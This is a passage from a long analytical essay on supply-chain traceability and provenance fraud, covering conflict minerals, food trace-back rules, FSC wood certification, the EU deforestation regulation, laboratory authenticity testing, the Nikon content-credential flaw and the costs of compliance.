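A US appeals court ruled in April 2014 that forcing companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" violated their freedom of speech. SEC staff then said that a company needed an independent audit of its due diligence only if it chose to call its products conflict-free. In April 2017, they said they would not recommend action against companies that left out the third step altogether.

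This guidance does not bind the SEC's commissioners, who could still enforce the whole rule. But *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden, describes the rules as being at "a practical standstill" and reports no notable regulatory change since 2017. Companies still had to make the country inquiry and file by 1 June 2026.

Companies now rarely submit audits. Seven of the 1,017 that filed in 2023 did, and none of the 100 companies in GAO's sample called its products conflict-free. The Department of Commerce was supposed to assess the audits' accuracy. GAO recommended in 2016 that the department plan how to do this, but as of February 2026 it had taken no further action.

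Due diligence has held up much better. An estimated 94% of companies did it in 2023, six years after SEC staff said they would not pursue those that didn't. Some people in the industry say this is because customers may otherwise take their business elsewhere. A provenance duty can therefore outlast its enforcement if buyers ask for the information, but companies tend to drop the independent audit, which costs extra and which buyers don't ask for. Filings also fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022. Mergers and companies leaving the stock market account for some of the decline, but some firms may also have stopped filing because they expected no penalty.

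In 2026, the pressure on the rule came from Congress rather than the SEC. The U.S. Congress's *H.R. 7085* (2026) would repeal the disclosure requirements. According to wtfvote.us (2026), a site that tracks bills, a committee voted 30 to 24 on the bill in January, and it was later placed on the House calendar. On 2 June, the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote to President Trump, asking him to end, revise or waive the rule. They argued that it drives American firms out of central Africa, leaves the minerals to China and produces no reliable information. They cited GAO's finding on violence but left out the SEC's objections to it.

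### One step back and one step forward in food

EU food law has applied its one-step rule since 2005, under Article 18 of Regulation 178/2002. Businesses must give authorities the names of their suppliers and customers on demand, but they don't have to identify consumers.

A bakery that buys flour from three mills and sells bread to 50 shops must be able to name the mills and the shops. But the European Commission's guidance confirms that the general rule does not require the bakery to record which flour went into which loaf. Without that record, an inspector who finds contaminated bread in one shop can trace the flour only to the three mills, and if the problem began at one mill, the inspector has to check all 50 shops. Each firm that mixes its supplies without keeping such records widens the search.

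A mill can comply with the rule without giving the bakery its farmers' names, so the rule largely avoids the difficulty that smelters raise about commercial secrets.

A 2011 outbreak of *E. coli* in Germany showed that the method can work but may take weeks. Authorities in Hamburg blamed Spanish cucumbers in late May. On 10 June, German authorities identified sprouts as the likely source, and on 5 July a European task force reported that a single lot of fenugreek seeds from Egypt was the most likely link between the German cases and a separate cluster in France. By then the outbreak had killed about 50 people. The EU responded with stricter rules for sprouts. Since 2013, these have required businesses to pass on batch-level information with each consignment.

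### The 2009 trace-back exercise

The United States had a similar one-step rule under a 2002 law on bioterrorism. In *Traceability in the Food Supply Chain* (2009), the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services tested the rule on 40 food products. Investigators tried to trace each product from the shop back through every earlier stage to the farm, or to the border if it was imported.

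They managed it for five. For another 31, they could identify only the firms that had probably handled the product. For the last four, they could not identify even the probable firms.

A chain of three hand-overs, each with an even chance of preserving the link, would succeed 12.5% of the time (0.5³), so a success rate of 5 in 40 can occur without terrible records at every firm. In the exercise, 59% of the firms failed to meet the record-keeping requirements, and a quarter did not know that the requirements existed.

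Ignorance was part of the problem, but even a firm that obeyed the law could break the trail. Distributors and shops did not have to record lot numbers, the codes that identify one batch of a product. A warehouse that received the same brand of tomatoes from several packers could name all of them but could not say whose tomatoes it had sent to a particular shop. Many firms also combined produce from different farms. The 31 partial successes resulted from a one-step rule that required records of companies but not of batches.

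Forty products are too few to estimate a national rate precisely, and the exercise predates most electronic record-keeping in the industry. But the same weakness appeared in 2018, when contaminated romaine lettuce from around Yuma, Arizona, made 210 people ill and killed five. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) identified 36 fields on 23 farms as possible sources. It traced only one group of cases, at a prison in Nome, Alaska, to a single farm. The prison had received whole heads of lettuce rather than a chopped mixture from several growers.

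### Lot codes that travel with the food

The FDA's 2022 traceability rule is meant to fix this for higher-risk foods, such as leafy greens, fresh-cut fruit, soft cheeses, eggs and many kinds of fish. Firms must make a record at points called critical tracking events, which include harvesting, cooling, initial packing, shipping, receiving and transformation (processing a food or combining it with others).

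The packer gives each batch of food a traceability lot code. Firms that only store or ship the batch may not replace the code. They record it and where it came from, and pass both on. Only a firm that transforms the food assigns a new code, and it must record the codes of the batches it used.

Suppose a factory makes bagged salad from lettuce with codes L1, L2 and L3 and gives the bags the code S9. The bags pass through two distributors to a supermarket. If a bag is suspect, an investigator can skip both distributors, because the supermarket's record for S9 identifies the factory that assigned the code or gives a reference for finding it. The factory's record links S9 to L1, L2 and L3, and the lettuce packers' records lead to the farms.

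The number of firms the investigator must question therefore depends on how often the food was transformed, not how often it changed hands. For the salad, the supermarket's record and the factory's record are enough to reach the packers, whereas a pure one-step trace would also have needed the distributors' records. Mixing still widens the search, but only to the three batches in the bag rather than everything the factory bought that week. Firms must normally hand over their records within 24 hours of a request, and in an outbreak the FDA can ask for a sortable spreadsheet.

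Nobody yet knows how well this works in practice, because the rule was due to apply in January 2026 but the FDA proposed moving the date to 20 July 2028. Congress then told the agency not to enforce the rule before that day. The FDA explained that even companies that were ready had worried about the original deadline, because they depended on accurate data from trading partners that were not ready.

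The Institute of Food Technologists ran two tracing pilots for the FDA in 2011 and 2012, one on tomatoes and one on processed foods with ingredients such as chicken, peanut butter and spices. It recommended standard data and better record-keeping, which became the basis of the 2022 rule's approach. In a better-known test, Walmart's staff took 6 days, 18 hours and 26 minutes to trace a packet of sliced mangoes to its farm by ordinary means, and 2.2 seconds with a shared blockchain database.

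The second figure measures how fast a computer can look up records that the participants had already entered, not how long they took to enter them or whether the entries were true. The difference between a week and a day matters greatly in an outbreak, but most of it comes from complete, compatible records and little from the blockchain.

### Certificates and credit accounts for wood

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a private certification organisation, requires every company that owns certified wood and processes or repackages it to have its own chain-of-custody certificate, up to the firm that makes the finished, labelled product. Each sales invoice must carry the seller's certificate code and the exact claim, such as "FSC 100%" or "FSC Mix". If one owner in the middle has no certificate, the next company can't make the claim, even if the wood is the same.

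Many manufacturers use FSC's credit system, a form of mass balance. Suppose a sawmill buys 100 cubic metres of certified logs and 300 cubic metres of other logs that meet FSC's minimum requirements, and half of every log becomes planks. The certified logs add 50 cubic metres to the mill's credit account. It can sell any 50 of its 200 cubic metres of planks with an FSC Mix claim, and must then deduct them from the account. Unused credits expire after two years.

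As with mass-balance cocoa, a customer with an FSC Mix table can't learn from the label whether it contains any wood from a certified forest.

Auditors check the credit account once a year through volume reconciliation. They compare the mill's certified purchases, sales and stock, and test whether its conversion rate is plausible. A mill that bought 100 cubic metres of certified logs and sold 90 cubic metres of certified planks would have to explain its unusually high conversion rate.

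The weakness is that each auditor sees only one company's books. Suppose an exporter sells 500 cubic metres of wood with an FSC claim but shows its auditor invoices for only 50, which match its certified purchases. The importer shows its own auditor a purchase of 500 and sales of 500. Both sets of books balance, even though 450 cubic metres were sold as certified without matching certified purchases. To catch this, FSC also uses transaction verification, collecting records from the companies in a supply chain and comparing sellers' reported sales with buyers' reported purchases. It does this for selected products and regions where it suspects problems.

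Certified companies don't publish these volumes, so nobody outside FSC can calculate a failure rate like GAO's for minerals. The main independent evidence comes from fraud investigations and laboratory tests, which the next section covers.

### The retreat in the EU deforestation rule

The EU's 2023 deforestation regulation covers wood, cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber and soya. The operator, meaning whoever first places one of these goods on the EU market, must investigate whether it comes from recently deforested land. The operator then files a due diligence statement in an EU database, normally with the coordinates of the plots the goods came from, and receives a reference number.

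The regulation originally also required large companies further down the chain to make sure that earlier firms had done their due diligence, and to file their own statements. This came close to a full-chain rule. But lawmakers postponed the start twice and removed most of the later companies' duties before the regulation's main duties had ever applied.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2650* (2025), the operator files the statement and must give the reference number to its customers. The first company after the operator must collect that number and keep it for five years. Later companies need to keep only the names and contact details of their direct suppliers and business customers. Inside Energy & Environment, a law firm's blog, confirms that these later companies no longer have to handle or transmit reference numbers.

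Suppose an importer brings Brazilian planks into the EU and files the statement. A factory keeps the statement's number and turns the planks into tables, which reach a furniture shop through a wholesaler. The wholesaler knows the factory and the shop, but the shop knows only the wholesaler, so an inspector who starts with a table in the shop has to go through the wholesaler and the factory to reach the statement.

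The regulation now combines a first-operator rule with a one-step rule, much like the 2010 timber regulation it replaces. It adds a central database, where an inspector finds a statement with a location at the end of the search.

The regulation's preamble gives two main reasons for the change. New projections showed much heavier traffic on the database than its designers had expected, and lawmakers wanted to reduce paperwork, citing a 2024 report on European competitiveness and trading partners' complaints about complexity. The projected load was partly due to the original design, which required later companies to file new statements for goods that already had one. Passing along the existing number would have put much less strain on the database, but every company in the chain would still have had work to do.

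Later companies still have some duties. Large ones must register in the database and, if they learn of a well-founded concern before they sell a product, verify that the due diligence was done properly. Any company that finds evidence of a violation after a sale must tell the authorities and its customers. National authorities must check between 1% and 9% of operators and large later companies each year, depending on the risk in the country of production. The maximum fine must be at least 4% of a company's EU turnover.

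The EU takes a "passive" approach to missing reference numbers, according to *EUDR*, a trade press article in BeverageDaily. A company that receives no number doesn't have to ask why, and may assume that its supplier isn't an operator. An importer that has done no due diligence could therefore sell to a factory without a number, and the factory wouldn't have to question it. Bo Li of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, told BeverageDaily that companies further down the supply chain won't catch a fraudulent statement or a missing number. She wants clearer guidance on when they should question a missing number, particularly for products that obviously contain one of the seven goods.

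The worry seems justified, because a missing number can now mean either that the supplier is a later company that lawfully has no number to give, or that it is an operator that should have given one. If every company had been required to pass the number on, a missing number would always have been a warning. Lawmakers could have kept most of the savings and closed this gap by requiring each supplier to state which kind of company it is.

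A second possible loophole concerns small producers in low-risk countries, who file a single short declaration and may give a postal address instead of coordinates. A larger company can also qualify if the part of its business that deals with the goods is small enough. A spokesperson for Koltiva, which sells traceability technology, told BeverageDaily that big companies had lobbied for clarity on how to use this provision. Koltiva would benefit from stricter tracing, but the regulation's wording supports its reading.

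Under the 2025 regulation, the main duties start on 30 December 2026, or six months later for many small businesses. There are no compliance records yet, so the loopholes are untested predictions.

### Where each scheme lost information

| Scheme | Where the trail broke | What the last party could still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict minerals | In suppliers' answers, and at the smelter, which mixes ore and keeps its sources confidential | Which smelters may have processed the metal, and whether they passed an audit |
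| US food in 2009 | Inside warehouses and factories that did not link incoming batches to outgoing ones | Which firms had probably handled the product |
| FSC credit system | At the first mill that mixed certified and other wood | That the seller's accounts contained enough certified wood |
| EU deforestation rule | After the first company behind the operator, by design | The name of the direct supplier |

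The food and mineral chains both lost information where someone mixed goods, but the loss is easier to prevent in food. A salad factory can record which batches it combined without giving away secrets, as long as only the FDA reads the record. A smelter can keep the same kind of record, but the SEC rule makes the phone maker file the report, and the smelter has commercial reasons not to share the information with another company. If the rule had required smelters to report to a regulator, more of the information auditors already hold could have reached someone with a duty to use it.

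The deforestation rule keeps the information but makes it slower to reach. Suppose each company can answer correctly from its records 95% of the time. An inspector who needs four correct answers in a row then succeeds 81% of the time (0.95⁴). If a reference number had also travelled with the goods, with a 95% chance of surviving each hand-over, the inspector would have had a second way to trace them. At least one of the two methods would have worked about 97% of the time if they failed independently. They probably wouldn't, since a company that loses its supplier's name is likely to lose the number too. The number would have helped most when a company in the middle had closed or refused to cooperate, because the next company would already have had it on file.

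## Laboratory tests and fraud cases

A product can have complete records that are false throughout. To detect this, someone has to examine the product itself and compare the result with the label. Laboratories have done this for wood, beef and fish. Prosecutors, UN experts and campaign groups have also reconstructed several frauds and shown where the false records began.

### Wood species in US shops

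For *Fraud and misrepresentation in retail forest products exceeds U.S. forensic wood science capacity* (2019), Wiedenhoeft, Simeone and colleagues bought 73 wooden products, including furniture, kitchen tools and musical instruments, from 29 large US retailers. They cut 183 specimens and identified the wood by its cell structure. The laboratory staff made their provisional identifications without seeing the sellers' claims.

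The claims were wrong for 45 of the products (62%). Thirty contained the wrong wood, five had the wrong construction, such as a veneer sold as solid wood, and ten had both faults. About a fifth of the species errors could have been honest mistakes, because some related trees are hard to tell apart when they aren't in flower.

Wiedenhoeft and colleagues stress that their error rate doesn't apply to all wooden goods in the US, because they deliberately bought products advertised as containing high-risk species. They also counted a product as wrong if any piece was wrong, which is normal in law enforcement but raises the rate for products with more pieces. If each piece independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, a one-piece chopping board would fail 10% of the time and a five-piece chair 41% of the time.

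Wood anatomy usually identifies the genus rather than the species, and it rarely shows where a tree grew. A chair correctly labeled "oak" could still be made of wood from an illegally logged forest.

There are also too few experts to test much of the market. Those who answered the survey identified about 830 specimens a year. Even if they tripled their work, they could check only about 1,000 products, while the US imported more than 93 million pieces of wooden furniture in 2017. Five laboratories took a proficiency test with 55 specimens, and the best identified 76% correctly.

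### The origin of birch

Chemical tests can help show where a tree grew. Stable isotope ratios in wood (the proportions of heavier and lighter atoms of the same element) vary with the local environment, and so do the amounts of trace elements. World Forest ID, a consortium that includes Kew Gardens and the World Resources Institute, collects reference samples from known places and uses a statistical model to predict the values for places between them. A laboratory can then check whether a plank's chemistry is consistent with its claimed origin.

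World Forest ID applied this to birch on the UK market that was certified by FSC or PEFC, another forest certification scheme. Nearly half of the wood did not come from the declared country, according to Timber Industry News' *Sanctioned Russian timber continue to flow into UK, EU market* (2025). The result can't be applied to certified oak or pine, because birch is unusual. It grows widely in Russia and Belarus, and sanctions have given traders a strong reason to hide those origins.

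The test also makes mistakes. Lesprom's *Nonprofit combats illegal timber in EU with wood chemical signatures* cites a paper in *Nature Plants* in which World Forest ID's model detected 40% to 60% of false origin claims. Suppose 20 of 100 products have a false origin, and the test detects half of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 80. It would flag 14 products, fewer than the 20 with a false origin, and four of those 14 accusations would be wrong.

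The paper's detection rate is hard to reconcile with the UK result. If the UK tests had caught only half of the false origin claims and never flagged a true one, nearly all the birch would have had a false claim. More likely, the UK tests were more sensitive than the paper's model, or some of the claims they flagged were true. FSC's complaint is that the samples are anonymous, so it can't easily identify the companies responsible.

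### Horse DNA in beef

In 2013, Irish food inspectors found horse DNA in a beef burger during a survey of meat authenticity. That burger led to the discovery of a Europe-wide problem, according to MerrionStreet.ie, the Irish government's news service. The EU then organised tests of beef products in every member state and repeated them a year later. The table combines the European Commission's results with those that UK food companies sent to their regulator, as reported by Food Safety Magazine.

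| Tests | Who took the samples | Number | Positive | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU programme, 2013 | Authorities | 4,144 | 193 | 4.7% |
| Company tests reported to the EU, 2013 | Food companies | 7,951 | 110 | 1.4% |
| UK company tests from February 2013 | Food companies | 50,876 | 47 | 0.09% |
| EU programme, 2014 | Authorities | 2,622 | 16 | 0.6% |

The highest rate is about 50 times the lowest, although all the tests looked for the same thing. Companies choose which suppliers to test and may test a trusted one many times. The UK figures also cover a long period after the scandal broke, when companies had a strong reason to drop doubtful suppliers. No new positives appeared after the first quarterly report in June 2013.

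Even the official programme doesn't give a rate for the whole EU market. Each country took between 10 and 150 samples in 2014, depending on its size, according to FoodNavigator's *EU horsemeat testing shows improvement* (2014). The largest country therefore took at most 15 times as many samples as the smallest, although Germany has well over 100 times as many people as Malta. The 16 positive results came from seven countries.

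The fall from 4.7% to 0.6% is too large to be chance. It shows that less horse was getting into beef products, but not that meat fraud fell overall, because dishonest traders knew by 2014 that inspectors were looking for horse.

### Mislabelled fish

DNA tests of seafood produce an even wider range of results. *An Authentication Survey on Retail Seafood Products Sold on the Bulgarian Market* found the wrong species in 22 of 199 products (11%). It compares this with the rate of 4% to 14% in Luque and Donlan's meta-analysis of studies up to 2017. The review *Molecular Barcoding* cites one study that found 3.7% in France and another that found 31.1% in Belgium.

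Part of the variation in mislabeling rates comes from how mislabeling is defined. *Mislabeled and ambiguous market names in invertebrate and finfish seafood conceal species*, a Canadian study of 109 invertebrate and 347 finfish samples, found that about a third of the samples from Calgary had a wrong or improper name. Excluding disputes about wording lowered the rate to about a fifth.

Researchers also tend to test fish they already suspect, such as expensive species with cheap substitutes. A meta-analysis reduces the effect of chance in small studies, but if most of the studies have this bias, the average has it too.

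### Tagged ore from Congo and Rwanda

Laboratory tests can show that a label is wrong but seldom who was responsible. To establish that, investigators need records and witnesses. Few schemes have attracted as many investigators as the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI), which runs the most widely used system of numbered tags for tin, tantalum and tungsten ore from the DRC and Rwanda.

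Global Witness' *ITSCI is unwilling to address its failures* (2022) compares tagged ore with mine output in Nzibira, an area of the Congolese province of South Kivu. In the first quarter of 2021, tagging agents attributed 82,859 kg of ore to seven approved mines. Local officials and people in the industry estimated that these mines had produced only 16,128 kg, which would leave about 80% of the ore unexplained. The agents attributed 22,825 kg to one mine, Chembeke, which had an estimated output of 348 kg.

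ITSCI (2022) rejects the comparison because it leaves out about 18 other mines in the area that ITSCI had assessed itself. Global Witness replies that the official statistics attribute all the ore to the seven mines and don't list the others. If ITSCI's explanation is right, most of the ore may have come from acceptable mines, but the records still attributed it to the wrong ones. But several of Global Witness's sources said that some of the ore came from mines linked to armed groups and child labour.

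The same pattern appeared on a larger scale in North Kivu. Recorded coltan (tantalum ore) output at one concession fell from 800 tonnes in 2017 to about 120 in 2021, while output at the neighbouring concession, where ITSCI tagged the ore, rose from just over 100 tonnes to 843. ITSCI attributes the first concession's decline mainly to the loss of a river that miners used for washing ore. Global Witness cites aerial images showing more than a thousand miners still working at the first concession, which suggests that people were carrying ore to the neighbouring one to have it tagged.

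ITSCI also argues that Global Witness expects too much of it, because it is not a certification programme and does not guarantee that ore is conflict-free. A phone maker that treats an ITSCI tag as proof of origin is therefore assuming more than ITSCI says it promises. In 2021 ITSCI reported 1,325 incidents, of which 876 concerned tagging, implausible quantities or other custody problems. It had 120 permanent field staff for about 2,500 sites.

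In April 2024, the M23 militia captured the mines at Rubaya, which produce about 15% of the world's tantalum. The militia sent at least 150 tonnes of coltan to Rwanda that year, which UN experts called the largest contamination of the region's mineral supply on record, according to Reuters' *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025). ITSCI had suspended tagging in the area around Rubaya, so nobody could legally trade the ore. But a July 2025 report by UN experts found that traders in Rwanda mixed it with local ore and exported it as Rwandan. The experts named an ITSCI member, Boss Mining Solutions, as one of the buyers.

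In Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), one smuggler said that the exporting company in Kigali attached the tags to the ore, and another said that he could call the Rwandan mining authorities, who would bring as many as he needed. The tags were genuine but indicated a false origin. These witnesses are anonymous participants in an illegal trade, so their accounts need support from other evidence. Some comes from the UN experts and some from ITSCI, which opened 51 inquiries into implausible quantities or false origins in Rwanda between October 2024 and March 2025.

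ITSCI disputes the scale of the smuggling. The UN experts estimated that smugglers were bringing in 120 tonnes of coltan a month from May 2024, which would total 960 tonnes by the end of the year, but ITSCI points out that tagged exports rose by only 300 tonnes in 2024. Global Witness answers that smuggling was already heavy before M23 took Rubaya, so the new ore could have replaced ore that traders smuggled earlier.

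In July 2026, ITSCI added that it had recorded only about half of Rwanda's 2025 exports of the three ores. Its recorded coltan exports fell by 13% (316 tonnes) that year, while official coltan exports rose by 9% (212 tonnes), so the growth happened outside the scheme. But these figures also imply that ITSCI recorded about 2,400 tonnes of coltan in 2024, roughly the whole official total, and about four fifths of the official total in 2025. The overall share for 2025 was low mainly because of tin and tungsten. ITSCI's reply therefore does little to answer the allegations about coltan in 2024.

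ITSCI has suspended six Rwandan exporters. At least two suspended companies then worked with a rival tagging scheme, Better Mining, while still buying smuggled coltan, according to traders who spoke to Global Witness. Better Mining denies tagging any such ore.

A laboratory could have checked the ore's origin before export. German scientists developed a method that does this by chemical composition, but Rwanda questions its reliability and has repeatedly refused to use it. Exporters do have their ore tested for metal content, and Global Witness saw one result above 41% tantalum, far higher than is typical for Rwandan coltan. Later audits didn't catch the problem either. All eight smelters that processed Rwandan coltan had passed the industry's audit, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DRC & Rwanda* (2026). Apple has told its suppliers that their smelters must stop buying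 from both countries.

### Organic grain from Missouri

Randy Constant, a farmer and grain dealer in Missouri, sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain between 2010 and 2017. According to US prosecutors, he falsely marketed over 90% of it as organic. The scheme brought in at least $142 million in sales. Most of the grain went into animal feed, so farmers who otherwise followed the organic rules unknowingly sold meat and eggs that weren't organic. In 2019, a court sentenced Constant to more than ten years in prison.

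Constant had real organic fields and certificates, which he used to sell conventional grain, some of it mixed with organic grain. Three farmers in Nebraska admitted supplying non-organic grain knowing that he would sell it as organic.

A farm's organic certificate shows a buyer that the farm may sell organic grain, but not how much it has already sold to others. A farm with 1,000 certified acres that yield 120 bushels each can honestly sell 120,000 bushels. If it sells that amount to each of five mills, every mill sees a plausible quantity and a valid certificate. Only someone who adds up all five sales can see that 480,000 of the bushels are falsely sold as organic. Since March 2024, US rules have required organic certifiers to compare quantities in this way and to trace products back during inspections.

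### Horsemeat sold as beef

The best-known product in the 2013 scandal was Findus lasagne. A factory in Luxembourg made it for the French company Comigel, using meat from another French company, Spanghero. Spanghero bought the meat through a Dutch trader, Jan Fasen, whose company was registered in Cyprus. The meat came from abattoirs in Romania.

The abattoirs had correctly described the meat as horse. French investigators found that Spanghero received it under the customs code for horse and sold it as beef. In 2019, a Paris court convicted Fasen and a former Spanghero director.

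The false record therefore began in the middle of the chain, after an accurate first record and before the factory minced the meat into sauce. Each company could name its direct supplier and customer, as the EU's one-step rule requires. This helped investigators trace the meat quickly once tests had found horse, but it didn't prevent the fraud, because the rule covers who sold the meat rather than what kind it was.

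### Certified birch panels

FSC investigated certified birch by comparing companies' sales with their customers' purchases. FSC's *Results of the Eurasia birch wood panel investigation* covers the 2023 transactions of 665 certificate holders. Neither this investigation nor a similar one on birch plywood found evidence that certified companies had bought from Russian firms after FSC withdrew from Russia in April 2022. Some certified companies were still selling Russian wood they had bought earlier, which FSC allows.

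But some companies had falsified documents, and others gave up their certificates after the investigation began, possibly to avoid handing over their data. After each departure, FSC could no longer check that part of the chain. Some companies in Eastern Europe had recorded only "hardwood" or "softwood" instead of the species, often through carelessness. FSC has blocked eight companies over the plywood findings.

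These results and World Forest ID's tests can both be right, although they seem to conflict. A company that launders Russian birch is unlikely to record a Russian supplier, so comparing invoices won't find one. Suppliers in China, Kazakhstan and Turkey told undercover investigators from Earthsight, an environmental group, that they were laundering sanctioned Russian birch plywood into the EU. They may have exaggerated to win a customer, and Earthsight has no proof that the European buyers knew. If the suppliers were telling the truth, the false origin entered the records in a country between Russia and the EU, and an honest importer's books would still balance.

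### Where the false records began

One plausible hypothesis is that most fraud occurs when someone creates the first record or mixes goods, and that honest companies then pass the false record on.

| Case | Where the false claim entered | What later buyers received |
|---|---|---|
| Congolese ore | At tagging, near the mines or in Rwanda | A genuine tag with a false origin |
| Organic grain | At the first sale, by a certified farmer and dealer | A genuine certificate for a real farm |
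| Horsemeat | At a trader or processor in the middle of the chain | Invoices and labels for beef |
| Birch panels | Probably at suppliers between Russia and the EU | Falsified or vague documents |

The ore and grain cases fit the hypothesis well. In both, mixing also hid the evidence, because false goods travelled with real Rwandan ore or real organic grain. The birch case fits only partly, and the horsemeat case doesn't fit, because its first record was true and the mixing came only after the lie.

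Seafood provides more evidence against the hypothesis. *Molecular Barcoding* describes a South African study that found the wrong species in 9% of samples from wholesalers and 31% of samples from shops. If the samples were comparable, most of the false labels in the shops must have been introduced after the wholesale stage. *Statistical Modeling of Seafood Fraud*, a 2026 study of Vancouver, likewise notes that mislabelling can happen at any stage from production to sale. Wiedenhoeft and colleagues make a similar point about wood, where a seller can't pass off veneer as solid timber until a factory has made the veneer.

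A better hypothesis is that fraud enters where someone writes a new record that the next buyer can't compare with the goods or with an independent source. The first record is always such a point, because there is nothing earlier to compare it with. Mixing often creates another, and so does a trader who replaces a label, even if the goods stay the same. In the railway station example, a newsroom could do this by stripping a picture's old record and signing a new one.

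The second half of the original hypothesis was that honest companies pass the false record on. This holds for the factory that made the lasagne and probably for most of Constant's customers. It is less convincing for ore, because Global Witness found that at least five of Rwanda's seven largest coltan exporters had bought from Rubaya, and several of its sources said they had sold to these companies directly.

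### Nikon's revoked certificates

A camera that signs its photographs is supposed to secure the first record in a content pipeline. In August 2025, Nikon added content credentials to its Z6III camera through a firmware update. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that a flaw let him get the camera's valid signature on an image it hadn't taken. Nikon suspended the service and then revoked all the certificates it had issued.

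The camera signed a false statement about where the image came from, so nobody had to break the cryptography or steal a key. Similarly, an official can attach a genuine tag to smuggled ore.

After a camera's certificate is revoked, the files the camera has already signed still have matching hashes and mathematically correct signatures, but a validator that checks for revocation should no longer trust the signer. This affects honest photographers as well as forgers, because a genuine photograph and a false one can carry the same kind of record.

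A trusted timestamp can sometimes show that a genuine file predates a security failure. If a thief steals a signing key in June, a photograph with a trusted timestamp from May is still credible. Nikon had no safe earlier period because the flaw was in the firmware that introduced the signatures. Signing a picture again doesn't solve the problem, since the new signature would prove only that the file existed on the later date. The original raw file or other pictures from the same scene would be better evidence.

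False images may also continue to pass as genuine. A validator that doesn't check for revocation will still accept them, and one that follows the weak revocation rules in version 2.2 of the standard, which Golaszewski and colleagues criticised, may accept them too. If a newsroom had trusted a false picture, removed Nikon's record and signed its own, Nikon's revocation wouldn't affect the new record. The newsroom would have to find the picture and withdraw its own record.

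ITSCI faced the same difficulty with stolen ore. From January 2025, M23 looted more than 500 tonnes of tagged and untagged minerals from exporters' warehouses, and the UN experts have video of its fighters tearing off tags. ITSCI immediately cancelled the tags and logbooks for the looted ore. But once traders in Rwanda had mixed it with locally mined ore, it no longer carried the cancelled numbers.

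### Fraud that nobody detects

These cases came to light because somebody looked in the right place, so they can't show how common fraud is or where most of it happens. Suppose 100 frauds occur when the first record is made, and traders in the middle of the chain commit another 100. If investigators catch 5 of the first group and 20 of the second, traders will account for 80% of the detected cases but only half of the fraud.

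Some lies are also much easier to detect by testing than others. DNA tests can distinguish horse meat from beef, but no laboratory test can reliably distinguish organic grain from conventional grain with no pesticide residues. Constant's fraud lasted about seven years. Similarly, Horshack's demonstration doesn't show whether anyone had already used the Nikon flaw to deceive people.

A clean result needs the same caution. UK authorities found no horse DNA in the 150 samples they took in 2014. Even if they had chosen the samples at random, a true rate of up to about 2% would be consistent with that result. A rise in reported incidents can mean either more fraud or more careful inspectors.

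Investigators can estimate how much fraud goes undetected if they have two independent ways of finding it. Suppose auditors find 40 false shipments and whistle-blowers report 30, of which 12 are on both lists. The auditors have then found 12 of the whistle-blowers' 30 cases, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all false shipments, there were 100 in total, and 42 of them are on neither list. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It works less well for fraud, because a careful forger hides from both groups, which makes the estimate too low.

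## What tracing costs and who pays

A company subject to a tracing rule has fixed costs, such as new software and staff training, and costs that grow with the number of suppliers it has to question and the number of items it has to record. Suppose a company spends $100,000 on software and training, $125 on each of 50 suppliers, and a hundredth of a cent on each of a million items. Its total is $106,350. The items account for only $100 of that, so making each record cheaper would save the company very little.

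### Forecasts for conflict minerals

According to GAO, when the SEC adopted its conflict minerals rule in 2012, it expected companies to spend $3 billion to $4 billion initially and $207 million to $609 million a year afterwards. The SEC's earlier estimate was $71.2 million. Tulane University criticised that estimate for leaving out many affected companies and put the initial cost at $7.9 billion. The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), an industry lobby, estimated $9 billion to $16 billion. Tulane thought this was too high, arguing that NAM had inflated the number of suppliers and ignored how many suppliers manufacturers have in common.

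Schwartz and Nelson (2016), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Conflict Minerals Rule*, traced the SEC's estimate to its sources. The lower end came from Tulane's model with a few inputs changed, and the upper end came from NAM's. Both models assumed that 5,994 companies would have to file. The figure for small companies' computer systems came from seven replies to a survey sent to 3,839 electronics firms, and the SEC doubled it for large companies. The upper estimate also included $1.39 billion for audits of small suppliers, which the rule doesn't require.

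### What companies reported spending

Tulane surveyed companies in June 2014, just after the first filings, and 112 of the approximately 1,300 filers replied. Extrapolating their answers to all filers gives a total cost of $709.7 million, or $545,962 per company. According to Posner (2015), staff spent 6 million hours on the work, about 4,600 hours per company. Posner assigns these figures to the second year of filings, but Stinson Leonard Street (2014) gives the same total for the first.

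The survey did not cover suppliers' spending, so it can be compared only with the part of the SEC's forecast for filing companies. The table divides that part of the lower estimate by 5,994 companies. The Race to the Bottom's *Cost of Compliance with SEC Conflict Minerals Rule High* itemises the survey totals, which the table divides by 1,300.

| Cost per filing company | SEC's lower forecast | 2014 survey |
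|---|---|---|
| Staff time and outside help | $4,300 | $439,000 |
| Computer systems | $262,400 | $106,400 |
| Independent audits | $34,500 | $500 |
| **Total** | **$301,300** | **$546,000** |

The average filer therefore spent more than the SEC had forecast, although filers spent less in total. The SEC had forecast a total of $1.8 billion for this group, assuming more than four times as many filers as there turned out to be.

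The SEC's model also assumed that 72% of filers would be small, with annual sales below $100 million. It forecast costs of about $227,000 for a small company and $492,000 for a large one, fairly close to the survey averages of $190,330 for small companies and roughly three times that for large ones. The forecasts were close partly by luck. The model allowed too little staff time, at 40 hours for a small company and 100 for a large one, but its overestimates for computers and audits made up for most of the shortfall.

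National Law Review's *Costs of Conflict Minerals Compliance (1 of 3)* (2017) argues that costs were lower than forecast mostly because industry developed better tools, and that the original estimates were not inflated. The tools surely helped, since a shared questionnaire and a public list of audited smelters saved each company from designing its own. But they can't explain why 4,700 fewer companies filed than expected.

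Only 9% of filers replied to the survey, and companies that dislike a rule have a reason to overstate its cost. Schwartz and Nelson conclude that the rule probably cost much less than the SEC forecast, but that no reliable total exists. The survey provides no figure for suppliers, whose costs made up $1.2 billion of the SEC's lower estimate.

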